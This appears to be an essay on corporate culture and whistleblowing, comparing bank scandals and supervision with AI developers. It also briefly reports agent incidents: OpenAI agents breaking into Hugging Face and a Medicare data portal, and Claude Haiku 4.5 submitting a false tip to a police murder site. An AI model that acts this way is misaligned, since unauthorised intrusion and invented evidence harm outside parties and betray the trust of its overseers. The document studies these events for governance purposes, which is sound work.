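The bank's control staff also had little reason to escalate improper sales, because until well into 2015 they believed that these caused no "customer harm", by which they meant fees and penalties. The directors' consultants later found that only 1.7% of the accounts that customers never funded had incurred charges that the bank didn't reverse. By the staff's definition, almost all of these accounts were harmless, even if a banker had used someone's personal details without permission to open them.

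Lawyers, auditors and personnel staff also handled misconduct one case at a time. The cases reached the board, but in a form that hid the pattern. In 2009 the reports to the audit committee sorted suspicious activity into 21 categories and put faked sales under "False Statement". Another quarterly report, of 50 to 150 pages, listed sales misconduct next to embezzlement and tellers who had forced their cash drawers to balance.

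AI developers can lose bad news in the same three ways. Companies decide for themselves what counts as a serious incident, and an agent's odd behaviour can look like an isolated bug to the engineer who fixes it. Whether fear also keeps staff quiet depends on what happens to people who speak up.

### Bank staff who spoke up

Paul Moore ran regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, from 2002 to 2004. He later told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board about a sales culture that had outrun the bank's controls. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him and gave the job to a sales manager who had never run a risk function. Moore accepted a settlement that required him to keep silent. KPMG, which also audited the bank, investigated his claims and found no fault with HBOS.

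Lloyds, a rival bank, rescued HBOS in 2008. Moore went public the following February, and Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the UK's financial regulator, resigned while denying that he had dismissed Moore for speaking out. Moore's warning was mostly about sales to ordinary customers, whereas the losses that sank HBOS came largely from corporate and overseas lending. Listening to him might therefore not have saved the bank, but dismissing him removed one of the few senior people willing to tell the board to slow down.

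In 2016 an anonymous letter meant for the board of Barclays criticised a senior recruit and the chief executive Jes Staley's role in hiring him. Staley regarded the letter as an unfair personal attack and asked the bank's security staff to find the author. Colleagues told him to stop, but he tried again a few weeks later, believing he now had clearance. The security staff sought help from an American law enforcement agency but never identified the author. In 2018 UK regulators fined Staley £642,430 and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job. The incident suggests that a channel to directors does not protect its users if the chief executive can order a search for them.

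In 2017 the US Department of Labor ordered Wells Fargo to pay $5.4 million to a manager in the Los Angeles area who had lost his job in retaliation for reporting suspected fraud by two bankers.

Most research on whistleblowing covers companies in general, not banks. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% were fired, resigned under pressure or saw their duties change significantly. The sample contains only discovered frauds, so it can't show how many stayed hidden because employees expected this treatment.

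*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) used records from a company that runs hotlines for other firms. Firms whose staff reported more problems internally went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements. A well-run firm may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, so the hotlines may not explain the whole difference. Still, the finding suggests that a low number of complaints is a worse sign than executives tend to assume. In April 2015, Tolstedt told the risk committee that hotline allegations about sales had fallen by 10%, and presented this as evidence of progress.

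### What departing AI staff signed

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), his refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. The clause was a kind of clawback, but it would have punished honest criticism instead of misconduct.

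After the press reported the practice, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company. Altman said that he had not known about the clause and that the company had never used it, though the news site Vox then found his signature on company documents granting such powers. A threat like this can silence people even if the company never carries it out, because they never test it. Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

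In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that laws protecting people who report crimes did little to help, since most of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If that failed, they wanted staff to be free to go public, as long as they did not reveal trade secrets. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

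Less is public about the other developers. In 2025 an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, to stop promoting a memoir critical of Meta because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement. Her book was not about AI safety, but Meta could presumably use the same kind of clause against a former AI researcher. xAI's exit terms are not public.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

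OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff at the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked for an independent account of the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of violations, but did not describe any. Sinkewicz (2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*) relayed a more specific allegation from The Wall Street Journal, that the researchers had shared secrets with an outside AI safety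 organisation. The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, answered in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the directors' safety committee and two advisory groups.

| Researcher | Reason, according to the researcher | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, which a manager told him only verbally | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
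| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had it for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |
| Balesni | He believes that he put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

It is hard to judge who is right. Wang concedes that she opened a message that wasn't meant for her, and a company with dangerous models has good reason to be strict about information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but it hasn't said publicly which rule anyone broke. The most useful evidence would be the written rules in force in September and whether other employees who shared similar material kept their jobs.

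Even if the dismissals were fully justified, they could discourage other employees, because someone who doesn't know what the three did wrong will avoid everything they were doing, including frank conversations with METR. The researchers asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups. Doing so would take little effort and would help honest employees whichever account is correct.

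They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to reduce METR's access. The company replied that it had not abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later that month 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

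In an earlier disputed case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a planned product on child-safety grounds. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody outside the company could prove or disprove retaliation in such a case. Koch, one of the three, is hardly neutral, since he helps AI whistleblowers for a living and has argued elsewhere that the October dismissals show the dangers of letting AI companies police themselves, but he seems right on this point.

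### Two people who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He warned that AI might escape human control and wipe out humanity, and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. His posts drew more than 100 million views and led three senators who had disagreed about AI to back the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

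Anthropic's staff were not hiding their view that the technology is dangerous. Coxon's warning alerted the public to a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable, rather than to a concealed test result.

David Robinson's complaint was closer to the bank cases because it was about how decisions are made. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and left after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He wants developers to work like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems catch human mistakes. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, quotes him saying that OpenAI's "culture is broken".

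OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, and it had some evidence for this. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) notes that the company had recently cancelled a model over faults found in testing and paused training of its most advanced models. Robinson would say that the company reacts to problems once they appear, which can be true even if its practices are improving.

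Neither man's account is as detailed as the warning a Wells Fargo investigator wrote in 2004. Robinson probably knows enough to write a similar one, but whether he could publish it depends on what his confidentiality obligations cover.

### How long governments waited

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

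In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, and the police called the delay unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

| Incident | Developer | When it happened | Wait before the authority heard | Damage |
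|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal breach | OpenAI | June | About three months | Minor direct effects |
| False murder tip | Anthropic | July | About two months | The site treated it as spam |

Both delays were long, but at least in the Philadelphia case, part of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incident. Late discovery is a different failure from withholding bad news, and a deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident does not address it. Wells Fargo's monitoring team, which followed up only the most extreme cases, had the same weakness. A developer that rarely searches its agents' logs will have little to report and will look well run.

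The number of disclosures is also a poor basis for comparing companies. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed much less. Their agents may behave better, or the companies may search less thoroughly or publish less of what they find. Punishing OpenAI for disclosing more would encourage the others to disclose less.

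AI developers' descriptions of harm deserve the same caution as Wells Fargo's. Anthropic described the impact of its models' unauthorised actions on outside websites as "minimal". That may be fair, since a spam filter caught the false tip. But an agent that can invent evidence for a murder inquiry is worrying even if it did little damage in one case, just as an unauthorised account was worrying even if it cost the customer nothing.

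### Reporting deadlines and protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which Meta has refused to sign, sets specific deadlines.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | What it covers | Protection for staff |
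|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Mainly deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Similar to California | None of its own, but general state law protects reports of serious public danger |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Serious incidents involving a model | People who report breaches of the Act, since August 2026 |

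A wait of two or three months would miss every deadline in the table, if the rules applied. California's rules probably wouldn't cover either incident, because nobody died or was hurt and neither incident clearly showed a raised risk of catastrophe. The European code is broader, and an intrusion like the Medicare breach would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach if it happened there. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, might also require a report.

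California's whistleblower protections have similar gaps. The law counts harm as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he probably wouldn't have qualified. Korbak worked on safety, but the law covers reports to managers, the state's attorney general and federal authorities, not to outside evaluators such as METR.

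The law requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel and to pass what it collects to directors at least every quarter, which would bypass a manager like Tolstedt. But Wells Fargo's audit committee received quarterly summaries of hotline reports for years and missed the pattern, so the channel's usefulness depends largely on whether someone adds up the cases before directors see them.

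Congress has several proposals to protect AI whistleblowers but has not passed any of them. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed similar protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in to illustrate the difference such protections would make, since it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned the government.

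Other bills cover reporting by the company itself. One, described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), would make developers report dangerous capabilities, which could warn officials before any incident. The SAFE AI Act would require incident reports and impose civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the act the strongest of three comparable bills, but notes that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. OpenAI has itself asked Congress for mandatory incident reporting, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

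### Confidentiality and silence

Some secrecy protects the public. A report on how an agent got into a health insurer's portal could help other attackers until the insurer fixes the flaw, and details of a model's biological abilities could help someone make a weapon. Leaks can also harm safety work. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model to the press, and say the resulting article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit designs that people can't monitor.

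These are good reasons to keep information from the public, but not from directors or from officials who can guard a secret. Banking has handled this distinction better. A bank employee can give confidential documents to bank regulators, who must protect them, and since 2011 the SEC has banned companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting it about possible violations of securities law. Most employees of AI developers in the US have no comparable way to report a danger that breaks no law.

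A company can also have legitimate reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, such as the privacy of the people involved. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could read the file in private and then say whether the three researchers broke existing rules, without revealing what they shared. A developer could make this routine by requiring its directors to review any dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect, except in urgent cases such as theft. Managers would lose some speed and discretion, and directors might usually side with them. But a manager who expected to explain a dismissal to the board would have more reason to put the grounds in writing first.

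## How supervisors assess a firm's culture

A checklist inspection could have confirmed that Wells Fargo had a hotline, JPMorgan had risk limits and Credit Suisse had an independent risk department. After the financial crisis, a few bank supervisors began to look instead at how people in a bank make decisions, challenge one another and report problems. This is usually called a culture assessment. Supervisors are well placed to do it because they have a legal right to see a bank's records and question its staff, and they can choose what to ask.

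### How the Dutch central bank examines a boardroom

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank of the Netherlands, started these assessments in 2010. VoxEU describes it as the first supervisor in the world to treat culture and behaviour as risk factors. DNB had concluded that many firms had adequate governance structures before the crisis, but that directors behaved badly within them. Conley, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?*, report that two of its staff spent seven months reading research on organisational psychology and leadership. DNB then hired four psychologists, two management experts and two lawyers. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015) explains the method to other supervisors. A typical assessment of a board goes like this:

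1. Target. The supervisors who follow a firm's finances pass on their concerns. One team complained of "something about the way these people behave" that it could not grasp. DNB also picks firms from its risk scores, or examines one subject, such as decision-making, at several firms at once.

2. Question. The assessors read about the firm's market, governance and pay, then choose what to investigate. At one large institution nobody could tell whether the executives or the non-executive directors were in charge, so they concentrated on the non-executives. They also choose one strategic decision to reconstruct, such as a merger or a new product, and meet the board in person to explain their plans.

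3. Documents. They read the minutes and planning papers for that decision, and each director fills in a self-assessment of how the board works. Some directors have sent a CV instead, or written that they did not understand the questions.

4. Interviews. DNB considers these the core of the method. Assessors ask each person what their formal role in the decision was, what they actually did, and why. They also listen for recurring words. On one board everybody talked about "respect", which turned out to mean that the directors were still too polite to criticise each other.

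5. Survey and observation. Employees at all levels may answer questions about how leaders decide and communicate. Late in the assessment, two supervisors sit in on a board meeting. They pay little attention to the subject and watch who speaks, for how long, and whether anyone disagrees.

6. Finding. Each interviewer sorts the evidence alone before the team compares notes, and the team accepts a conclusion only if several methods support it. Colleagues who took no part, some of them from the Dutch markets regulator, challenge the reasoning. The team then rates the firm red, orange or green.

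7. Follow-up. DNB prefers what it calls a "challenging dialogue" with the board to a written report. If directors can't recognise their own risky behaviour, the rating is red and DNB demands changes quickly. Orange means serious risks that have not yet caused major financial trouble. In either case supervisors return to check.

Suppose a board's minutes record a unanimous vote for an acquisition. In interviews, four of the seven directors say they had doubts and mentioned them to a colleague afterwards. At a meeting the supervisors observe, the chief executive gives his opinion first on every item and nobody contradicts him. A useful finding would be that directors hear his opinion before giving their own, so their doubts come out too late. This is easier to prove and to fix than a domineering personality. The board can ask him to speak last, and the supervisors can check a year later whether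 he does.

By 2015 DNB had done more than 50 assessments of banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices. More than half of the boards had serious problems, typically a dominant chief executive and docile colleagues. DNB chose firms according to risk, so this proportion doesn't show how common such problems are across all firms. After eight years a team of 13 had completed about 100 assessments, according to FINSIA, a professional body for Australian finance. The head of the team, Wijnand Nuijts, told his Australian hosts that the method was not a panacea.

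### Commonwealth Bank and "chronic ease"

APRA, the Australian supervisor, commissioned its inquiry into Commonwealth Bank in August 2017, the same month that the country's financial intelligence agency sued the bank over breaches of money-laundering rules. The bank had also charged customers for financial advice they never received, and its insurance arm had used an outdated definition of a heart attack. Laker and colleagues used much the same methods as DNB, but on a far larger scale. They sent nearly 10,000 staff a survey of 61 statements to agree or disagree with, held 11 focus groups with about 110 randomly chosen managers, and asked 11 executives how their committee worked. They also analysed the chief executive's weekly emails to staff, which rarely mentioned risk.

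Laker and colleagues found complacency at Commonwealth Bank from the top down. Executives explained poor results by saying they had done their best, or blamed hostile media and changing public expectations. Australia's economy had grown for 27 years without a recession, and the bank ranked first on many financial measures, so its staff assumed it was well run. Safety specialists in industries such as aviation and nuclear power try to maintain "chronic unease", a habit of expecting the next failure. Laker and colleagues concluded that the bank had the opposite, "chronic ease".

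The survey alone could have missed how slowly the bank dealt with problems. More than 90% of respondents agreed that the bank had made their responsibilities for risk clear, and its auditors kept reporting high awareness of risk. Staff also felt safe raising problems, partly thanks to a campaign that began in 2014. But relatively few agreed that people dealt with problems before they became serious. In the bank's records, the panel found that staff had repeatedly extended deadlines and had reopened issues they had marked as resolved. A supervisor who only counted reports, or only asked whether employees were afraid to speak, would have rated the bank well.

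The panel also found that the "voice of risk" was weak. Few respondents thought that risk and compliance staff had as much influence as other employees. This was partly because colleagues doubted their skills and saw them as bureaucrats who produced forms. Finance staff had more influence over investment decisions. Managers did cut bonuses for poor handling of risk, but of the 281 people whose bonuses were cut in 2015–16, 207 lost 10% or less.

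One cause was a culture of trust and teamwork, which most firms would be proud of. The firm's leaders had introduced it to replace the internal competition that their predecessors encouraged. People then consulted too widely, avoided criticism, and excused bad results because a colleague had meant well. At other firms, DNB's assessors often found one dominant person silencing the board, but here people withheld criticism without being silenced.

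### What a capital add-on costs

APRA published the findings in May 2018 and required the bank to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital. The bank also signed a legally enforceable undertaking. Commonwealth Bank (2018) announced that it had 60 days to agree a plan with APRA that named an executive responsible for each remedy. An independent reviewer would report to APRA every three months.

Unlike a fine, the extra capital stayed with the bank, but the bank had to finance more of its business with shareholders' funds, which cost more than borrowed money. If shareholders expect a return six percentage points higher than lenders do, A$1 billion of capital costs an extra A$60 million a year. Commonwealth Bank was earning more than A$9 billion a year, so the direct cost was under 1% of profit. The add-on probably mattered more as a public mark of failure that only APRA could remove.

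APRA (2020) halved the add-on that November, citing progress. The reviewer, the consultancy Promontory, judged all the recommendations complete by September 2021, and APRA (2022) removed the rest a year later. The wait was sensible because it let APRA see whether the changes would last. According to Commonwealth Bank (2021), Promontory called the change in the bank's thinking about customers "little short of transformative" and said that colleagues now welcomed challenge in meetings.

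Promontory's verdict is favourable, but it is not strong evidence. The bank appointed Promontory, with APRA's approval, and Promontory's American business was one of the three consulting firms that had paid to settle claims of watering down reports for banks. A repeat of the 61-statement survey would show whether staff noticed the transformation, but nobody has published one.

APRA then asked 36 banks, insurers and pension trustees to assess themselves. It imposed a capital add-on of A$500 million on National Australia Bank because of the weaknesses the bank described, according to FX News Group, and one of A$250 million on the insurer Allianz. As with AI incidents, punishing disclosure can discourage it, but if a supervisor did nothing, firms would learn that admitting weaknesses has no consequences. One solution is to punish hidden problems much more heavily than disclosed ones. Westpac,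 another large bank, also assessed itself, but APRA still had to investigate it in 2020 and obtain a binding promise to repair its culture and governance.

### Can a survey measure culture?

APRA next tried to compare firms. Its *Transforming risk culture* describes a pilot survey of about 40 questions, each matched to one of ten aspects of risk culture. APRA invited about 11,600 employees and promised them anonymity, and the average response rate was 62%. The three aspects with the worst scores were risk governance and controls, decision-making and challenge, and responsibility and accountability, according to ifa's *APRA to release results of pilot risk culture survey*. By November 2022, APRA had sent surveys to more than 230,000 employees at 61 firms (Libatique, 2022, *APRA boss on improving the risk culture in financial services*).

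Survey results on risk culture are hard to interpret. In APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture*, which covers 18 banks, staff at the largest banks gave more favourable answers than staff at regional banks and credit unions. APRA suggests that large banks have more developed risk management because their businesses are more complex. But the largest banks' misconduct had dominated a royal commission, and their staff had since been through years of training. That training taught them the approved answers and may also have made them better at their jobs, and agreement scores can't separate the two effects. The consultancy Guerdon Associates noted that APRA had not compared the bank results with an earlier survey, so readers could not easily tell whether anything had improved.

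Surveys are more useful for finding differences within a firm. Suppose 250 of a company's 2,500 employees work on safety. If 90% of the others say they can raise concerns freely but only 40% of the safety staff agree, the company-wide figure is still 85%.

Many firms would be pleased with 85%, and most would publish it.

DNB tried a numerical scale in an early version of its programme and dropped it. Its staff decided that assessing culture requires judgement, and that a fixed set of variables would encourage firms to tick boxes. A similar problem arose at Wells Fargo, where branch staff manipulated the customer surveys that reassured executives.

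### The bankers' coin tosses

Another approach is to measure behaviour. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results online. The employees knew in advance which side would win them about $20 a toss. No one could tell whether an individual had cheated, but honest reports from a large group should average close to 50% wins.

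Before the tosses, the researchers asked a random half of the bankers about their jobs and the other half about everyday matters such as television. The second group reported 51.6% wins, which is consistent with honesty. The first group reported 58.2%. If they reported every true win, they misreported about 16% of their losing tosses as wins. Questions about work had no such effect on 133 employees from other industries. The researchers concluded that something about the bank's business culture weakened its staff's honesty.

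In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated Cohn and colleagues' experiment with 1,282 people from five populations, including 768 bankers in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific, six times as many bankers as in the original study. Reminding these bankers of their work did not make them significantly more dishonest. Cohn and colleagues replied that selective participation might explain the difference, since a bank that expects to look bad can decline to take part.

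The study with the larger sample deserves more weight, and the claim that banking in general makes people dishonest has not held up. But the first result came from a single firm with its own habits, and could still be true of that firm. Both results fit the Dutch approach of examining firms one at a time. Neither study tested whether people who cheat on coin tosses also cheat customers, and a supervisor could hardly use the test regularly, because staff would soon learn what it was for.

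### Do assessments change anything?

Conley and colleagues interviewed 25 people about the Dutch programme: DNB staff, executives of supervised firms, and the lawyers and consultants who advise them. They concluded that the programme's tangible effect "remains unproven". An independent consultancy had praised the programme after speaking to directors of nine firms and to other experts, but it mostly reported opinions of the method.

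The interviews describe some specific changes. DNB's assessors helped persuade one dysfunctional chief executive to leave, and he later thanked them because he had known he was wrong for the job. One director was furious at a report, but within two years his firm had made the changes it proposed. At another firm, the supervisors returned to find little change and lasting resentment. A lawyer who advises many boards said non-executive directors now asked tougher questions. These accounts come from people who agreed to talk, and several bankers declined.

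A proper test of DNB's programme would compare firms it assessed with similar firms it did not. A before-and-after comparison would overstate the programme's effect, because supervisors choose firms that look troubled, and some of those would recover anyway. DNB could also check whether firms it rated red in 2012 later lost more money than firms it rated green. It keeps individual results confidential to protect trust, but it could publish that comparison without naming firms.

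Some bankers criticised the programme as too weak and others as too strong. The second group suspected that a bad assessment would count against them when DNB decided whether they were fit to hold office. DNB's staff denied any direct link, but one adviser believed the suspicion was what made boards listen. If so, the programme's effect depends on a power that DNB says it does not use. Mirea Raaijmakers, who used to lead such assessments, similarly thinks that people really change only when they feel pain, according to Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*.

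Observing meetings was the most sharply disputed method. DNB's supervisors told one banker that a bullying chief executive can fake good behaviour for only half an hour, and the meeting they had watched lasted three hours. Another banker said that his directors acted strangely with supervisors present and settled their disputes beforehand, in case DNB mistook disagreement for dysfunction. If his experience is typical, an assessment meant to encourage open debate can lead directors to avoid it in meetings. DNB requires findings from several methods to agree, which offers some protection, but the same people could also mislead supervisors in interviews.

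Another objection is that a supervisor who demands a different style of leadership is in effect writing rules that parliament never passed, since no Dutch law forbids a dominant chief executive. Bankers also complained that DNB had not assessed its own culture. The New York Fed, which supervises many of the largest American banks, did something similar in 2009, when it asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, why its staff had missed the coming crisis. He found that they were too deferential to the banks and afraid to speak up to their own bosses. Supervisors who depend on a firm's cooperation, and may one day want to work there, can easily adopt its point of view.

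### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is strong recent evidence that supervisors can identify a problem without solving it. The bank's assets had tripled in two years, to more than $200 billion, as technology start-ups deposited their cash. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March depositors withdrew $42 billion.

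The Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank the month after the bank failed in March 2023. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had criticised its governance and downgraded it in 2022, a year in which it went about eight months without a chief risk officer. When its model showed a breach of the limit on interest-rate risk, the bank changed the model's assumptions, as JPMorgan had done ten years earlier. Supervisors were still drafting an enforcement agreement when depositors ran and, unlike APRA, had imposed no financial cost on the bank for delaying fixes.

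In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, argues that such failures will recur whoever is in charge. He points out that Congress never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, so nobody can say whether they are doing enough until a bank fails, when almost anyone can blame them. Supervisors are necessary because banks' balance sheets are opaque, but outsiders find the supervisors' own work just as hard to judge. Agencies respond by standardising that work, which discourages the judgement that distinguishes supervision from enforcing rules and burdens banks with pointless demands. Tarullo thinks artificial intelligence may eventually be the best remedy, because it could help supervisors understand complex firms.

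American regulators have since moved away from judgement. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%. The same month, the OCC and another federal agency proposed to reserve formal criticisms mainly for practices that could cause material financial harm. A reasonable argument for this narrower focus is that supervisors with 31 complaints about one bank might have done better to insist on the one about interest rates.

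A test based only on financial results would probably have cleared Commonwealth Bank. Its largest penalty, A$700 million for breaching anti-money-laundering law, was less than a tenth of a year's profit. Bad habits often show up before losses do, and culture assessments are meant to catch them in that time.

### Proposals to supervise AI developers

No AI developer has a supervisor in the banking sense. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would forbid companies to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accept supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview employees, sit in on meetings and find out about models that a company uses only internally. At first they would mostly spread good practice from one developer to another. If they found serious dangers, they could delay a release, require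 changes or revoke a licence.

Wills mainly argues that nobody yet knows what detailed rules for AI should contain. Supervisors could learn while they watched, and act without waiting for new legislation. He concedes that they might defer to companies that pay far better than governments, use their discretion arbitrarily, expand their remit, or become a target for hackers who want the companies' secrets. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues for supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, and concludes that frontier AI meets that test.

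Dedicated continuous supervision, a more intensive version, would assign a permanent team to each developer. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working solely on each of the eight largest American bank groups. Doing the same for five AI developers would take about 100 people. Even at $500,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year, which the companies could pay through a levy, as banks often do. That is a small expense, and raising the money would be much easier than finding 100 people who understand both frontier models and company politics.

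Banks' experience suggests some precautions. Supervisors can assign staff to a different developer every few years, make them wait before taking a job at a developer they oversaw, and examine one issue across several developers at once. They can also inspect models and sensitive records on the developer's premises instead of taking copies away.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, oppose licensing on broader grounds. They expect it to concentrate the technology in a few companies, which would make society more vulnerable if one of them failed. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse. Their objection is weaker against a regime that only inspects the few companies already at the frontier, but Wills's proposal also includes the power to revoke a licence.

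Tarullo thinks modern bank supervisors should uphold the compromise between lending and safety already built into capital rules. AI developers have no equivalent of capital rules, so their supervisors would have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. A legislature could make that decision easier by setting some limits first, or by telling supervisors to hold each company to its own safety framework and to forbid late amendments.

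He also describes the problem with giving an agency only drastic powers. In the 19th century the OCC could close a bank that broke the law, but closing one over a modest breach would have deprived a town of credit, so it often held back. In 1966 Congress let the OCC order banks to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it added fines. An AI supervisor that could only revoke licences would face the same problem, especially with a company whose model millions of people used at work.

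### What exists already

Embedded evaluators are the closest equivalent to bank supervisors inside an AI developer. METR's staff at Anthropic studied how fast research was accelerating, but not whether employees felt able to object to a launch, and they had no power to order changes.

Public scorecards cover more companies in less depth. In the summer of 2025, outside experts graded developers for the AI Safety Index, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. They gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. The grades are based mainly on what companies publish or choose to tell the institute. A developer can improve its grade by publishing a better policy, which may be worthwhile, but Commonwealth Bank's good policies did not prevent its misconduct. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models mentions risk culture, and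 officials enforcing it could ask for evidence that is not available to the scorecards.

### A model assessment of an AI developer

An assessment of an AI developer could follow the Dutch method with a few changes. The team would need about eight people, including psychologists, engineers who can read test results, and someone who has supervised banks or nuclear plants. Each would need a legal right to see documents and hold private interviews. Employees would need protection from retaliation and a release from their confidentiality agreements for anything they told the team.

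The team would reconstruct two releases from the past year. One should be a launch that safety staff had doubts about, and the other a launch that everyone considered routine. The comparison matters because a reconstruction of a controversial launch alone would find objections and little else. For each release the team would read:

- every draft of the test summary, to see which warnings disappeared on the way to the executives
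- the launch schedule and each change to it, with the name of the person who asked
- the safety staff's requests for computing power, and what they received
- messages among the people who ran the tests in the week before the decision
- problem reports from staff, including those that someone closed and later reopened

Supervisors would also sit in on release decisions, incident reviews, and meetings of the safety advisory group and the directors' safety committee. To make it harder for the firm to stage these meetings, they could attend several of each kind over six months and choose the dates at short notice. They should then compare what they saw with the records of meetings they missed.

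A survey would go to all staff and give results by team, leaving out groups smaller than ten so that managers could not identify anyone. Each answer needs to be checked against a record, because employees may say what their company has taught them to say.

| Survey statement | Record to compare with the answers |
|---|---|
| I could say that a model is not ready without harming my career. | Promotions and departures of people who objected to a launch |
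| When I report a problem, someone tells me what happened to it. | Age of open reports; reports closed and reopened |
| Safety staff have as much influence on launches as product staff. | Dates that moved, and at whose request |
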